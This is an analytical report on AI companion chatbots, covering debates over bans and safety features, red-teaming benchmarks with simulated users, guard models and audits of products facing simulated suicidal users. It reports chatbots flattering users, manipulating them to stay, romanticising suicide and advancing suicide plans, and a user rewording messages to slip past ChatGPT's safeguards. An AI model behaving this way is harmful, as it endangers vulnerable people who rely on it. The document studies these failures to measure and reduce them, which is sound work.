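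Affection, constant availability and memory are a large part of what customers pay for. If these features also cause the harm, few people may want a safe version of the product.

Ambrose accepts much of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Ambrose writes that taking sycophancy out of chatbots "nullifies why many users turn to chatbots in the first place", and cites a study in *Science* that found users prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice. But that finding supports the critics' case at least as much, because if people prefer a chatbot that advises them badly, their choices won't drive it off the market.

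Bernstein argues that a company that makes its companion less addictive will lose users to rivals that don't, and therefore wants a legal minimum standard for all of them. In *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions* (Issues in Science and Technology), the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy also doubts that voluntary safeguards can overcome commercial incentives, and would start with a federal ban for minors.

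The reply is that companies can separate some of the features that create attachment. A companion can be warm without pleading with the user to stay. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), suggests that companies limit flattery and turn off simulated empathy and romance by default. Adults could create an account to turn these features on. Even Ambrose, who would leave the remedy to parental controls, criticises companions that become "sad" when a user does not log in every day.

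Some users also want something other than attachment. The Conversation's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) argues that by excluding minors, Character.AI also ended much creative and playful experimentation. A storytelling app could remove its characters' pleas and jealousy and keep most of its appeal. The critics' argument is stronger against an app that sells a devoted partner, because devotion is the main feature.

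### Safety labels and extra hours

A safety feature can also do harm by making the product look safe. A parent who would have forbidden a companion app may allow one with a teen mode, and a teenager who would have stopped after an hour may keep using it. Store ratings can have the same effect. Claypool points to Lovey Dovey, a companion app aimed at women that advertised "exciting romantic chats" while carrying a teen rating in Google's app store.

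Many parents, however, are not making a decision that a label could influence. In a survey Claypool cites, 66% of parents said they had "no idea" how their children were interacting with AI. If their children would use the app anyway, a safer version is an improvement. Ambrose adds that most users ignore warning labels, which would limit both the reassurance and the benefit the labels provide. But a parent may look for a teen rating even if the child ignores every on-screen warning.

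Labels would be more useful if they reported independent test results. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal agencies to develop such tests of safety for minors. In *ARI Calls for AI Evaluations on Kids Safety at CAISI, NIST*, MacKenzie reports that the group found current and proposed safeguards rely mainly on age gates and parental controls, and that few address how the models are designed. Official approval would probably reassure parents more than a company's own label, so a test that missed emotional overreliance could do more harm than having no test.

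Whether reassurance matters depends on how much extra use it causes. Total harm is the number of users times the average hours per user times the average harm per hour. The figures below are illustrative, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

| | Users | Hours each per week | Harm per hour | Total harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feature | 1,000 | 10 | 0.02 | 200 |
| Feature works, use unchanged | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
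| Feature works, hours double | 1,000 | 20 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Feature works, users and hours each rise by half | 1,500 | 15 | 0.01 | 225 |

A safety feature that halves the harm per hour of use does not reduce total harm if hours of use double. If a feature cuts harm per hour by only 20%, a 25% rise in hours is enough to cancel the benefit.

The formula treats every hour as equally harmful, which probably understates the harm of long sessions. If safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, a user's fifth hour in a day is likely to be worse than the first. A feature that attracts many occasional users might then add less harm than one that encourages a few people to stay all night.

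### Where users go after a ban

Some people who lose a companion look for another. In *Large Language Lovers* (2026), an interview study of people in relationships with AI companions, participants who were unhappy with OpenAI moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or models on their own computers. One had already started using "glow" in place of "love" to avoid setting off ChatGPT's safeguards. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, in which participants often tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

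Children may be able to get around the ban without switching to another service. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, notes that users could easily sign up with a false age. The adult version they would then get may be worse than the one they lost.

Suppose that everyone who obeys a ban either quits or moves to another app, and that those who move chat as much as before. Total harm after the ban, as a multiple of harm before it, then equals the share who move times the new app's risk relative to the old one. If 40% move, total harm rises by 20% when the new apps are three times as harmful (0.4 × 3 = 1.2) and falls by 20% when they are twice as harmful (0.4 × 2 = 0.8). These figures are also illustrative.

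This calculation assumes that the people who move are no more vulnerable than those who quit, but the most attached users are probably the most likely to move. Suppose a tenth of users suffer half the harm, and only they move. If the new app is twice as harmful, total harm is unchanged even though 90% of users have quit.

But users may also move to a safer product. JCOTS cites a study in which researchers simulated adolescents in crisis. General assistants such as ChatGPT responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots, which means companion chatbots failed about four times as often. If that ratio held for harm in general, a ban on companion apps would cut harm by about three-quarters even if every user moved to a general assistant. Conversely, a rule that drove a quarter of an assistant's users to companion apps would cancel its own benefit.

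A failed reply in a simulated crisis is only a rough proxy for harm, and the test did not measure emotional overreliance. Still, the comparison suggests that a ban limited to companion apps is less likely to backfire than one that also covers general assistants. But the narrower ban may miss much of the use of chatbots for companionship, since teenagers' preferred "companion" in a British survey that JCOTS cites was ChatGPT.

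### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

| Quantity | What researchers have |
|---|---|
| Number of users | Surveys and company counts that use different definitions |
| Hours per user | Averages for some platforms, up to 93 minutes a day on Character.AI according to Claypool |
| Extra use caused by reassurance | No good estimate |
| Harm per hour | No direct measurement, only counts of bad replies and reports of harm |
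| Share of users who move after a ban | Accounts of people moving, but no reliable share |
| Relative risk of the new product | Indirect comparisons, such as the simulated crises |

Harm per hour is hard to estimate even from real conversations. JCOTS describes a study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. The researchers selected people who had already reported harm, so the study can help explain how conversations go wrong but cannot show how often harm occurs per hour of ordinary use.

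Nobody can yet calculate whether a particular ban or safety feature would reduce total harm. To show that bans "just push users elsewhere", or that they don't, someone would need to know what share of users would switch to other products and how risky those products are compared with the ones they left.

### People with few alternatives

People with few alternatives to an AI companion lose the most from a ban. Scarleteen mentions people whose location, health, finances or sexual identity limits their options for human partners. Children can be in a similar position. In a British survey that Claypool cites, 12% of children who used companions said they had no one else to speak to. Among vulnerable children, including those with disabilities or special educational needs, the figure was 23%.

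Ambrose points to a shortage of mental health professionals that affects more than 122 million Americans, and to young people who want to discuss their sexuality or health privately. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) adds that children use companions to practise social skills and could use them for tutoring. A ban would not by itself replace these companions with therapists or friends.

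Critics reply that the relief may be temporary or may make things worse. Claypool accepts that some studies have found benefits, but argues that loneliness prompts people to seek company, and a chatbot that soothes the feeling could make them less likely to do so. Bernstein cites early research suggesting that young people with weak social skills are the most likely to retreat to chatbots and the least likely to seek the human contact they need. This pattern doesn't establish that chatbots weaken social skills, because shy teenagers may simply prefer chatbots. JCOTS, by contrast, cites a survey in which nearly 40% of teenage companion users said they had used skills they practised with AI in real relationships, though these self-assessments may be generous.

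The critics' better reply draws on the crisis simulations, in which companion chatbots did badly. A person with nobody else to talk to depends heavily on what the chatbot says in a crisis, so all-night availability is only an advantage if the chatbot responds well.

Abrupt removal can also harm users. Do and colleagues studied Reddit posts made around the time of 30 closures, restrictions and other changes to companion products. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes. Several of these increases were larger when the change cut off more of the relationship or when users got less help with the transition. The data describe online communities rather than the health of individual users, but they are a good reason not to close accounts overnight.

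Some young users want something between a ban and unrestricted access. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, quotes users who supported sensible limits for minors and the removal of sexual material, but objected to also losing emotional and creative support. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

A ban on new accounts would avoid most of this distress. Existing users could get several months' notice. They would be exposed to the product for longer, but fewer of them would lose a main source of support in a single day.

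### Children, adults in crisis and other adults

The case for a ban is strongest for children. JCOTS notes that their impulse control and critical thinking are still developing, and that American law already gives them extra protection. Children are also still learning to handle disagreement and embarrassment with other people, and a constantly agreeable companion gives them little chance to practise.

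But a single rule for everyone under 18 is crude. JCOTS reports that 13- and 14-year-olds trust chatbots' information more than older teenagers do, so a rule that suits the younger group may be too strict for a 17-year-old. New York's October 2026 law is narrower and requires companies to block "harmful features" for under-18s, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

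No ban can single out adults in crisis beforehand, because a company usually learns that someone is suicidal when they say so. Closing the account then could remove the only thing they are talking to. For this group, the useful choice is which crisis protocol to use, including how quickly a person takes over from the chatbot.

Many of the companies' best customers may also be vulnerable people. Claypool cites a Harvard case study in which Replika's own research found that heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, trauma, terminal illness or the loss of a job. Replika considered becoming a mental health app but decided against it. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, mentioned the "health and PR risks" of serving people close to crisis. But those people were already using Replika, and the decision did not remove the risk to them.

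Other adults have the strongest claim to choose for themselves, and a ban would probably deprive them of more benefit for each harm it prevented. Bernstein's proposed recall applies mainly to children. For adults, Bernstein sees promise in a legal duty of loyalty, which would require companies to put users' well-being ahead of keeping them on the platform. Such a duty would respect an adult's decision to have a companion while addressing the manipulation that can make it hard to leave.

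### Acting before the evidence is in

JCOTS found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional or relational harm across the population. Studies link harm to features such as sycophancy and obstacles to ending a chat, but many have small or unrepresentative samples and last only days or weeks. This evidence is too weak to support confident claims either that a feature is dangerous or that removing it would make the product safe.

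The commission nevertheless recommends legislation, because harm can accumulate while researchers wait for better evidence. It bases this partly on its conclusion that, with social media, voluntary commitments mostly failed and companies withheld data researchers needed. In *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids*, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that Meta agreed to stronger safeguards in an $18 billion settlement this year, long after the risks to children became apparent. Delay is especially harmful for children, because each year more of them reach the age at which they start using these products.

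Ambrose instead sees the same history as a warning against copying rules that did not work. This view has some merit, because JCOTS itself describes the evidence on social media and mental health as unsettled. The comparison with social media is therefore better evidence that proof can take many years than of which early rule would have helped.

A sensible way to choose between measures is to consider what happens if each turns out to be wrong. JCOTS recommends crisis protocols, incident reports, easy exits and a break reminder every two hours, followed by a review of the data after a year. An unnecessary break reminder is mostly annoying, and a legislature can repeal it. A mistaken ban takes away something people value, which some may not get back, and a mistaken decision to wait could lead to deaths.

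The Washington Examiner's *False GUARD*, an opinion piece on a proposed federal ban, raises the further objection that AI systems are improving and a ban could stop children from benefiting once those systems are safer. Bernstein would answer that a recall ends once the company proves its product safe. But a company that cannot offer companions to minors will have trouble collecting that proof. A workable recall would therefore need to allow supervised trials with teenagers, in which parents consent and independent researchers control the data.

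## Laboratory tests of models and filters with simulated users

Testing a crisis protocol on real people would mean letting people in crisis talk to a chatbot that might respond badly, so many researchers use simulated users instead. A simulated user is a language model, or sometimes a researcher, playing a specified character, such as a lonely nurse who has just quarrelled with her partner. The same simulated user can talk to several chatbots, which makes the chatbots easy to compare.

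### How the test works

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested ten language models with a benchmark called CompanionEval. It covers the 13 kinds of harmful behaviour identified in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, from sexual misconduct and self-harm to manipulation, control and disregard for the user's feelings. The test has five steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 split the 13 categories into 135 specific behaviours, such as dismissing the user's feelings as trivial. The researchers checked each one.
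2. GPT-4o wrote 100 user descriptions per category, 1,300 in all, from attributes such as age, job, mood and number of close friends. For each user it wrote a companion character to match and a two-sentence scenario leading up to the behaviour.
3. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user. Its instructions named the behaviour and told it to keep up the pressure if the companion deflected or tried to calm things down.
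4. The model under test played the companion. It saw only the character description and the conversation so far.
5. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the model judge, meaning a language model that scores transcripts in place of human raters. It labelled a conversation unsafe if any of the companion's replies showed the behaviour, even if later replies were good.

The unsafe rate is the share of conversations that the judge labelled unsafe. Liao and colleagues ran every setting at lengths of one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is one message from the user and one reply. They generated new conversations for each length. They left out the 1.6% of the 52,000 attempts in which Gemini's own safety filter stopped it from playing the user.

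| Model | Unsafe rate, 1 turn | Unsafe rate, 7 turns | Average of all four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.24% | 5.39% | 3.80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.49% | 8.12% | 6.70% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.72% | 9.86% | 6.99% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.73% | 9.62% | 7.97% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.63% | 18.45% | 11.54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.00% | 32.21% | 22.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.02% | 38.98% | 27.33% |
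| GPT-4o mini | 16.93% | 49.84% | 36.48% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.18% | 51.06% | 40.63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.02% | 57.91% | 43.18% |
| Average | 9.80% | 28.14% | 20.68% |

The worst model failed about eleven times as often as the best. The safer and less safe models both include downloadable and proprietary ones, so a small companion company could run a fairly safe model on its own servers. Switching to a safer base model may improve safety more than adding a filter to an unsafe one.

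These rates don't measure real-world harm, because the scenarios lead towards a failure and the simulated user pushes for one, which most users don't do. The test also covers base models with a short character description, without the filters and memory of a finished product.

Liao and colleagues conclude that even the five safest models are weaker on relational harms, but nearly all of the gap comes from infidelity, which includes a companion professing love for somebody else. The five models failed 9.54% of the time on the four relational categories (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity), compared with 6.37% on the other nine categories. Without infidelity, their average on relational harms falls to about 6.5%. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the infidelity tests.

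### Do safeguards wear down?

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but the rise in the unsafe rate from 9.80% to 28.14% does not by itself confirm this. A longer conversation also gives the model more chances to fail, and one bad reply is enough to make the whole conversation unsafe. Even if the safeguards never weakened and every turn carried an independent 9.8% risk, the chance of at least one failure in seven turns would be 1 − 0.902⁷, or about 51%.

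The measured rate rises much less than that, probably because scenarios differ in risk. Suppose the companion has a one-in-three chance of failing at each turn in 30% of scenarios and never fails in the other 70%. In this example, too, the chance of failing at each turn doesn't grow as a conversation goes on, yet the resulting rates are close to the measured ones at every conversation length.

| Turns | Measured | 9.8% risk at every turn | Steady risk in 30% of scenarios |
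|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 26.6% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 40.3% | 26.0% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

Because the fit is close, the rise is not evidence that safeguards weakened. Some weakening could still be hidden in an average over ten models and many scenarios.

Of the seven-turn conversations that failed, 16% first did so at turn 1, 40% at turns 2–3, 28% at turns 4–5 and 16% at turns 6–7. Among conversations that were still safe, the failure rate per turn was about 4.6% at turn 1, 6.1% at turns 2–3, 4.7% at turns 4–5 and 3.0% at turns 6–7. This rate rises briefly and then falls, as it would if the riskiest scenarios failed early.

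However, some failures probably began earlier than the timing data indicate. In the seven-turn conversations, 4.6% were recorded as failing at the first reply, compared with 9.8% of the one-turn conversations. The published prompts don't include the length of the conversation for either model, so the first replies should be about equally bad. The likely cause of the difference is that the judge had to quote evidence of a failure, but not necessarily the earliest evidence.

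Seven turns is also very short for a conversation with a companion. The Replika and Character.AI users whose chats Nguyen and colleagues studied contributed a median of 47 turns each, and an average of 439. A proper test of whether safeguards weaken as a chat gets longer would send the same dangerous message after 5, 50 and 500 turns of harmless chat and compare the replies.

### How much depends on the simulated user and the judge

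Liao and colleagues tried four models as the simulated user, on a sample of 130 settings and three companion models. The overall unsafe rate ranged from 5.13% when GPT-4o mini played the user to 18.65% when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. They chose Gemini for the main test because it provoked the most failures. That choice is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the rates in the main test therefore depend heavily on how well Gemini applies pressure.

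Simulated users also tend to be wordy, drift out of their role and lose track of what they want, according to *MirrorBench* (2026), a benchmark of how human such users seem. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a study of companion apps, deals with this by scoring each simulated message for fit with the described person before sending it.

In CompanionSafe, the model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed almost perfectly with human annotators on 390 conversations, with a kappa of 0.95 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Other judges were less reliable. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged conversations in which it had also played the companion, it labelled 1.55% unsafe, while the humans labelled 4.65% unsafe. The difference is only about four conversations, but it is a good reason not to have a model judge its own conversations.

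Judges do worse on real conversations when nobody tells them which behaviour to look for. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. For each conversation, the models had to choose between eight kinds of harm and "no harm". The best model was right about 85% of the time and the worst 26%. All 20 were poor at recognising manipulation. Even the best of them was wrong in a quarter of the conversations it labelled as manipulation.

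The models' false-positive rates (the share of safe conversations they called harmful) ranged from 3% to 90%. Mistral Medium 3 flagged 417 of the 465 safe conversations. These rates overstate how often the models would wrongly flag ordinary chats, because Ren and colleagues kept only conversations that at least four of six screening models had flagged. Every safe conversation in the set had therefore already misled several models.

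One person labelled the conversations, and their first labels agreed only moderately with the models' most common answer (kappa 0.59). The annotator then revised the labels with the models' answers in view, which may have corrected mistakes but probably also made the models look more accurate than they were.

### CompanionGuard, a filter trained on failures

Liao and colleagues used the failures from their benchmark to train CompanionGuard, a guard model for companion chats. For example, when a companion gives three kind replies and then threatens to leave if the user sees a friend, the conversation through the third reply becomes a "safe" training example, and the conversation through the fourth becomes an "unsafe" one. The researchers discard the rest of the conversation. Because the two examples differ by only one exchange, the guard should learn to detect what went wrong in that exchange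 rather than to flag the whole conversation. Training on whole conversations instead gave a false-positive rate of 45.90%, compared with 27.05% for this method.

The method relies on the judge to identify the first bad reply. If the judge often quotes a later one, as the timing data suggest, some of the "safe" examples already contain a bad reply.

The main score for CompanionGuard is its macro-F1. Precision is the share of a guard's flags that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. F1 combines them:

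F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, here the 13 harms and "safe", so a rare harm counts as much as a common one. A guard loses points if it flags a bad reply but labels it with the wrong harm.

CompanionGuard scored 68.31 out of 100, 30.95 points more than gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, an OpenAI guard model that was given the same list of harms. Much of this lead came from identifying the type of harm. On the simpler task of classifying replies as safe or unsafe, CompanionGuard's F1 was 77.46, slightly below the 78.61 of GPT-5.6 Luna, a general model not specially trained for the task. CompanionGuard also had an advantage because its test examples came from the same benchmark and judge as its training examples. Even so, its F1 on disregard was only 24.

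The published scores imply that CompanionGuard caught 390 of the 528 unsafe test examples and wrongly flagged 89 of the 329 safe ones. Interrupting more than a quarter of harmless replies would make a companion unusable, but ordinary chat should set off fewer false alarms, because most of these safe examples come from conversations that were about to turn unsafe.

Training on simulated failures evidently helps with real conversations, but much less than CompanionGuard's benchmark score suggests. On CompanionHarm, an outside set of 1,391 real companion conversations, its macro-F1 fell to 19.11. Judging from its accuracy and F1 there, it caught only 133 of the 420 unsafe conversations (32%) and wrongly flagged about 8% of the safe ones. It did better on the Replika conversations in AICompanionBench, with a macro-F1 of 41.52. On both outside sets, it beat the guard model it was built from when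 that model had the same list of harms.

### SHIELD, a supervisor made from a prompt

A company can also add a filter without training anything. SHIELD, which Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, describe, is an ordinary language model with instructions to watch for five problems:

- emotional over-attachment
- boundary violations
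- unethical role-play
- manipulative attempts to keep the user talking
- encouragement of social isolation

It reads the user's message and the companion's reply, then either lets the exchange pass or writes a warning.

The researchers gave five models 100 invented prompts, including ten technical questions as a control. One of the senior authors, who has worked as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the 498 usable replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of these, leaving 26, so the rate of inappropriate replies fell from 12.9% to 5.2%. It also flagged 22 appropriate replies.

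The test compares the same replies with and without SHIELD and counts every flagged reply as removed. The reported "50–79% relative reduction" is therefore the share of bad replies that SHIELD detected for each model. These shares come from small samples, from 8 of 16 bad replies for GPT-4.1 to 11 of 14 for Gemma 3 1B. SHIELD detected the largest share for Gemma, but it also had its highest false-alarm rate there, preserving only 84% of appropriate replies.

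SHIELD caught 59% of the bad replies when its instructions fully defined the five problems, but 30% when the instructions gave only the problems' names. Llama Guard 4, a guard model built for more general harms, caught none.

Each test consisted of one prompt and one reply, although SHIELD is meant to catch unhealthy patterns early. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and their reliance on a single annotator, and they call the work a proof of concept. No user saw a warning, so the study can't show whether people would heed one.

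### EmoAgent and its simulated patients

In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tried to measure harm to the user directly. GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, three for each condition, and filled in clinical questionnaires before and after talking to four popular Character.AI characters. Each patient had eight ten-round conversations with each character in each of two chat styles.

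Depression scores rose after 34% of the conversations in one style and 45% in the other. Delusion scores rose after more than 90% in both. These figures count any increase, even a single point. Clinicians consider a rise of five or more points on the 27-point depression scale meaningful. Rises that large were less common, and their frequency varied widely. For the character Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive, they followed 29.2% of conversations in one style and none in the other.

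The study had no control group in which simulated patients filled in the questionnaire twice with no chat in between, or with a chat about a neutral topic such as gardening. It therefore cannot show how much of the rise was due to the characters. The model's input also included the chat history when it answered the second time, so its answers may simply have continued the chat's dark mood. In addition, the depression questionnaire covers the past two weeks, so one short chat should hardly change the answers.

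The second part of the study tested EmoGuard, a set of supervising models that reads the conversation every three turns and advises the character on how to respond. Qiu and colleagues tested it on two combinations of character and style that had shown a high risk. With EmoGuard, the share of conversations after which depression meaningfully worsened fell from 9.4% to zero for Volkov and from 4.2% to zero for a character called Possessive Demon.

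In the first experiment, however, the same two combinations had produced rates of 29.2% and 8.3% without any guard. The rates had already fallen by half or more before EmoGuard intervened. Such drops are common when researchers retest the worst results from a small sample, because some of those results were due to chance. The remaining drop, which EmoGuard might explain, probably amounts to only a few conversations. Qiu and colleagues say their results cannot be generalised to real patients.

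### Detecting overreliance in real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem of simulated users by using chats donated by real users. They listed 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance. One is emotional deference, such as letting the companion decide whether the user is "overthinking" a quarrel. Others include treating the companion as irreplaceable and becoming distressed when it breaks character.

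Three to five people independently labelled each transcript turn by turn, and a label counted only if a majority agreed on it. Their agreement was fairly good for a subjective task. They labelled harm separately, and only when they could link it to the chatbot. For instance, sadness about a divorce did not count as harm just because the user mentioned it to the chatbot.

The researchers then used three open models to find the same behaviours, running them on their own computers to protect privacy. Each model received the message with up to five turns before and after it. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up passed the researchers' threshold, an F1 of 0.70 for the behaviour and a macro-F1 of 0.80. The two exceptions were users saying they no longer needed to talk to other people and users returning compulsively to the chatbot. These are among the most worrying signs on the list,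 but the data contained only five examples of one and a single example of the other.

The result is encouraging but overstates how well the detectors work. Nguyen and colleagues tried many set-ups and, for each behaviour, reported the one that scored best on the same data. Their test data also had one example of the behaviour for every four without it, while most of the behaviours are far rarer in actual chats. Users claimed an exclusive bond with the companion in only 16 of 12,726 turns. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the remaining turns would raise about 127 false alarms to find those 16.

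Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting on repeated patterns and starting with something mild, such as asking users what they think before the companion gives its opinion. A false alarm would then do less harm, but the company would have to track a user's most intimate messages over time, which creates a privacy risk.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, reduce that risk by looking only at the chatbot's side of the conversation. The Microsoft researchers built detectors for eight behaviours, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting itself as better than human friends. A classifier that needs little compute flags suspicious replies, and a model judge checks them. On human-labelled replies, this combination had an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76. But the training data left out requests for role-play, so the detectors may be less accurate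 on companion chatbots, which are nearly always in character.

### What a test without human users cannot show

Akpinar and colleagues argue that nobody can judge psychological harm from a single reply, because it depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. For example, "I missed you today" may please one user and lead another to stay at home. Tests with simulated users can't measure whether a chatbot causes people to stay at home, lose friends or miss sleep, and simulated users' questionnaire answers are also generated text.

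Simulated users also poorly predict how people react to what a chatbot tells them. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used language models to repeat an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded unsure about a college mathematics question, 14.6% of people relied on it. Of the four models simulating users, one relied on it 83.3% of the time and the other three never did. In a separate test of larger models, the closest match differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. All the models tested were fairly small or older open models, and newer ones may do better.

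*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The simulated customers made AI agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

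Comparisons between chatbots may be more reliable than the measured failure rates. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated users with detailed profiles rated AI assistants much as real people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing, with a correlation of 0.7. If this also holds for companions, the large gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3-32B is probably real, whatever their true failure rates. Small gaps are less certain. Luna looked safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini simulated the user, but marginally less safe when Luna did.

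None of these tests measures what the user does after the transcript ends. When a guard blocks a reply, the researchers record a success, even if a real user would have reworded the message or switched to another app.

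## Audits of companion apps and chatbots on the market

Auditors test a finished product through the same app or website that customers use, so they also see what it does besides replying, which a test of the base model would miss. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports two examples from testers posing as teenagers. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, the app asked for a star rating in the App Store. In a conversation about hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the user preferred.

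Testing chatbots on the market is realistic, but it gives auditors less control. They can't read the hidden instructions or change one component at a time, and a company may replace the model during the audit. The request to compare two replies suggests that OpenAI was trying out a new version at the time, so two testers may have used slightly different products.

### A simulated suicidal crisis on six products

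Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested two companion apps and four general assistants with a method they call MIRROR-Eval. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and one member is from the research organisation FAR.AI. The audit has three steps:

1. The researchers wrote six fictional users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, using Singaporean research on suicide. Each user has two versions. In one, the user has suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other they have a plan.
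2. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, played each user in conversations of 20 turns with the public version of each product.
3. GPT-5.4 acted as the model judge. It gave a reply a red flag for each of nine harmful behaviours it found, such as agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless, discouraging professional help or presenting itself as better than human company. It also recorded seven protective behaviours.

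The researchers tested Character.AI with three characters (Best Friend, Bully Cheerleader and Therapist), bringing the number of configurations to eight. They kept ten conversations for each combination of configuration, user and stage, or 960 in total.

| Configuration | Red flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 17.4 | 86.7% |
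| Character.AI, Best Friend | 15.9 | 85.0% |
| Character.AI, Therapist | 15.0 | 92.5% |
| Replika | 12.0 | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10.0% |

Companion apps averaged 15.1 red flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general assistants. Grok accounts for about 60% of the assistants' flags, and without it their average would be 2.7. Grok did about as badly as the companion app Replika, so a product isn't safe just because it's a general assistant.

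Once the user had a plan, Character.AI's Best Friend character drew slightly more red flags than its Bully Cheerleader character (21.2 per conversation, compared with 19.7), which suggests that including a bully did not make Character.AI look worse than it is. All three characters ran on the same model, and the choice of character affected the kind of harm more than the amount, with the bully shaming users who had suicidal thoughts and the friend agreeing with them.

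When the user had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps gave a crisis referral at some point in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. When the user had a plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

The companion apps also did more active harm at the planning stage. In 170 of 240 conversations, they romanticised suicide, helped advance the user's plan or gave information that could be used to carry it out. Replika's red flags rose from 6.0 to 18.0 per conversation. When the simulated widow said she was about to act on her plan, Replika replied, "Rest when you're ready".

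### Recognising the crisis did not ensure a safe reply

The judge also recorded whether each product recognized how serious the user's risk was. Grok did so in 85% of conversations and Claude in 88%, but 82.5% of Grok's conversations had five or more red flags, compared with 10.0% of Claude's. Across all the general assistants, recognizing the risk was only weakly associated with fewer red flags (a correlation of −0.165).

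Character.AI's Therapist named the risk in its reply to a middle-aged man and then mocked his drinking. Grok told a widow that her wish to die was "honest, not bad" and invited her to come back at three in the morning. Grok also gave a 13-year-old two crisis lines, but in the same reply told her she was allowed to wish she could vanish.

A company could therefore have a good detector and still fail at the next step of its crisis protocol, the response. Counting how often chatbots give a hotline number would also miss this failure, because Grok's reply to the girl would pass.

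In one Character.AI conversation, the user discussed a plan openly from the start, but the platform's filter, a product-layer safeguard, did not intervene until turn 18. The character resumed the subject in the next turn, and the chat contained no crisis number.

### How far to trust the scores

MIRROR-Eval depends on a single judge. Six professionals reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but Liao, Lim and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's labels with a human reader's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also come from the same company. Anthropic's Claude did best, so favouritism can't explain the ranking, but the judge could still be too strict or too lenient overall.

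The professionals disagreed most about the definition of "substituting professional care", which only four of the six accepted. The researchers revised their definitions afterwards. Substituting professional care makes up about 30% of the companion apps' red flags at the planning stage, but leaving it out hardly changes the comparison with general assistants. Companion apps would still have about 3.4 times as many red flags at that stage.

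Each failure also counts as one red flag however serious it is, so a reply that puts the chatbot ahead of the user's friends counts the same as one that helps with a suicide plan. Most of GPT-5.5's flags before the user had a plan were for putting the chatbot ahead of friends, and none were for helping with a suicide plan. The difference in danger between GPT-5.5 and the companion apps is therefore probably larger than the flag counts suggest.

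The 960 conversations come from only 12 scripts, each repeated 80 times. The large sample makes it unlikely that the differences between products on these scripts are due to chance, but it can't show how the products treat other kinds of users. The fictional users live in Singapore, and their English includes local slang that some models may misread.

Two of the fictional users are 13 and 17, but the paper does not give the age on the accounts used to play them. The researchers collected their data in mid-2026, months after Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chat, so the accounts on that platform were presumably registered to adults. If so, the Character.AI results show how the adult version treats someone who writes like a child, and do not test the platform's safeguards for children who give their real age.

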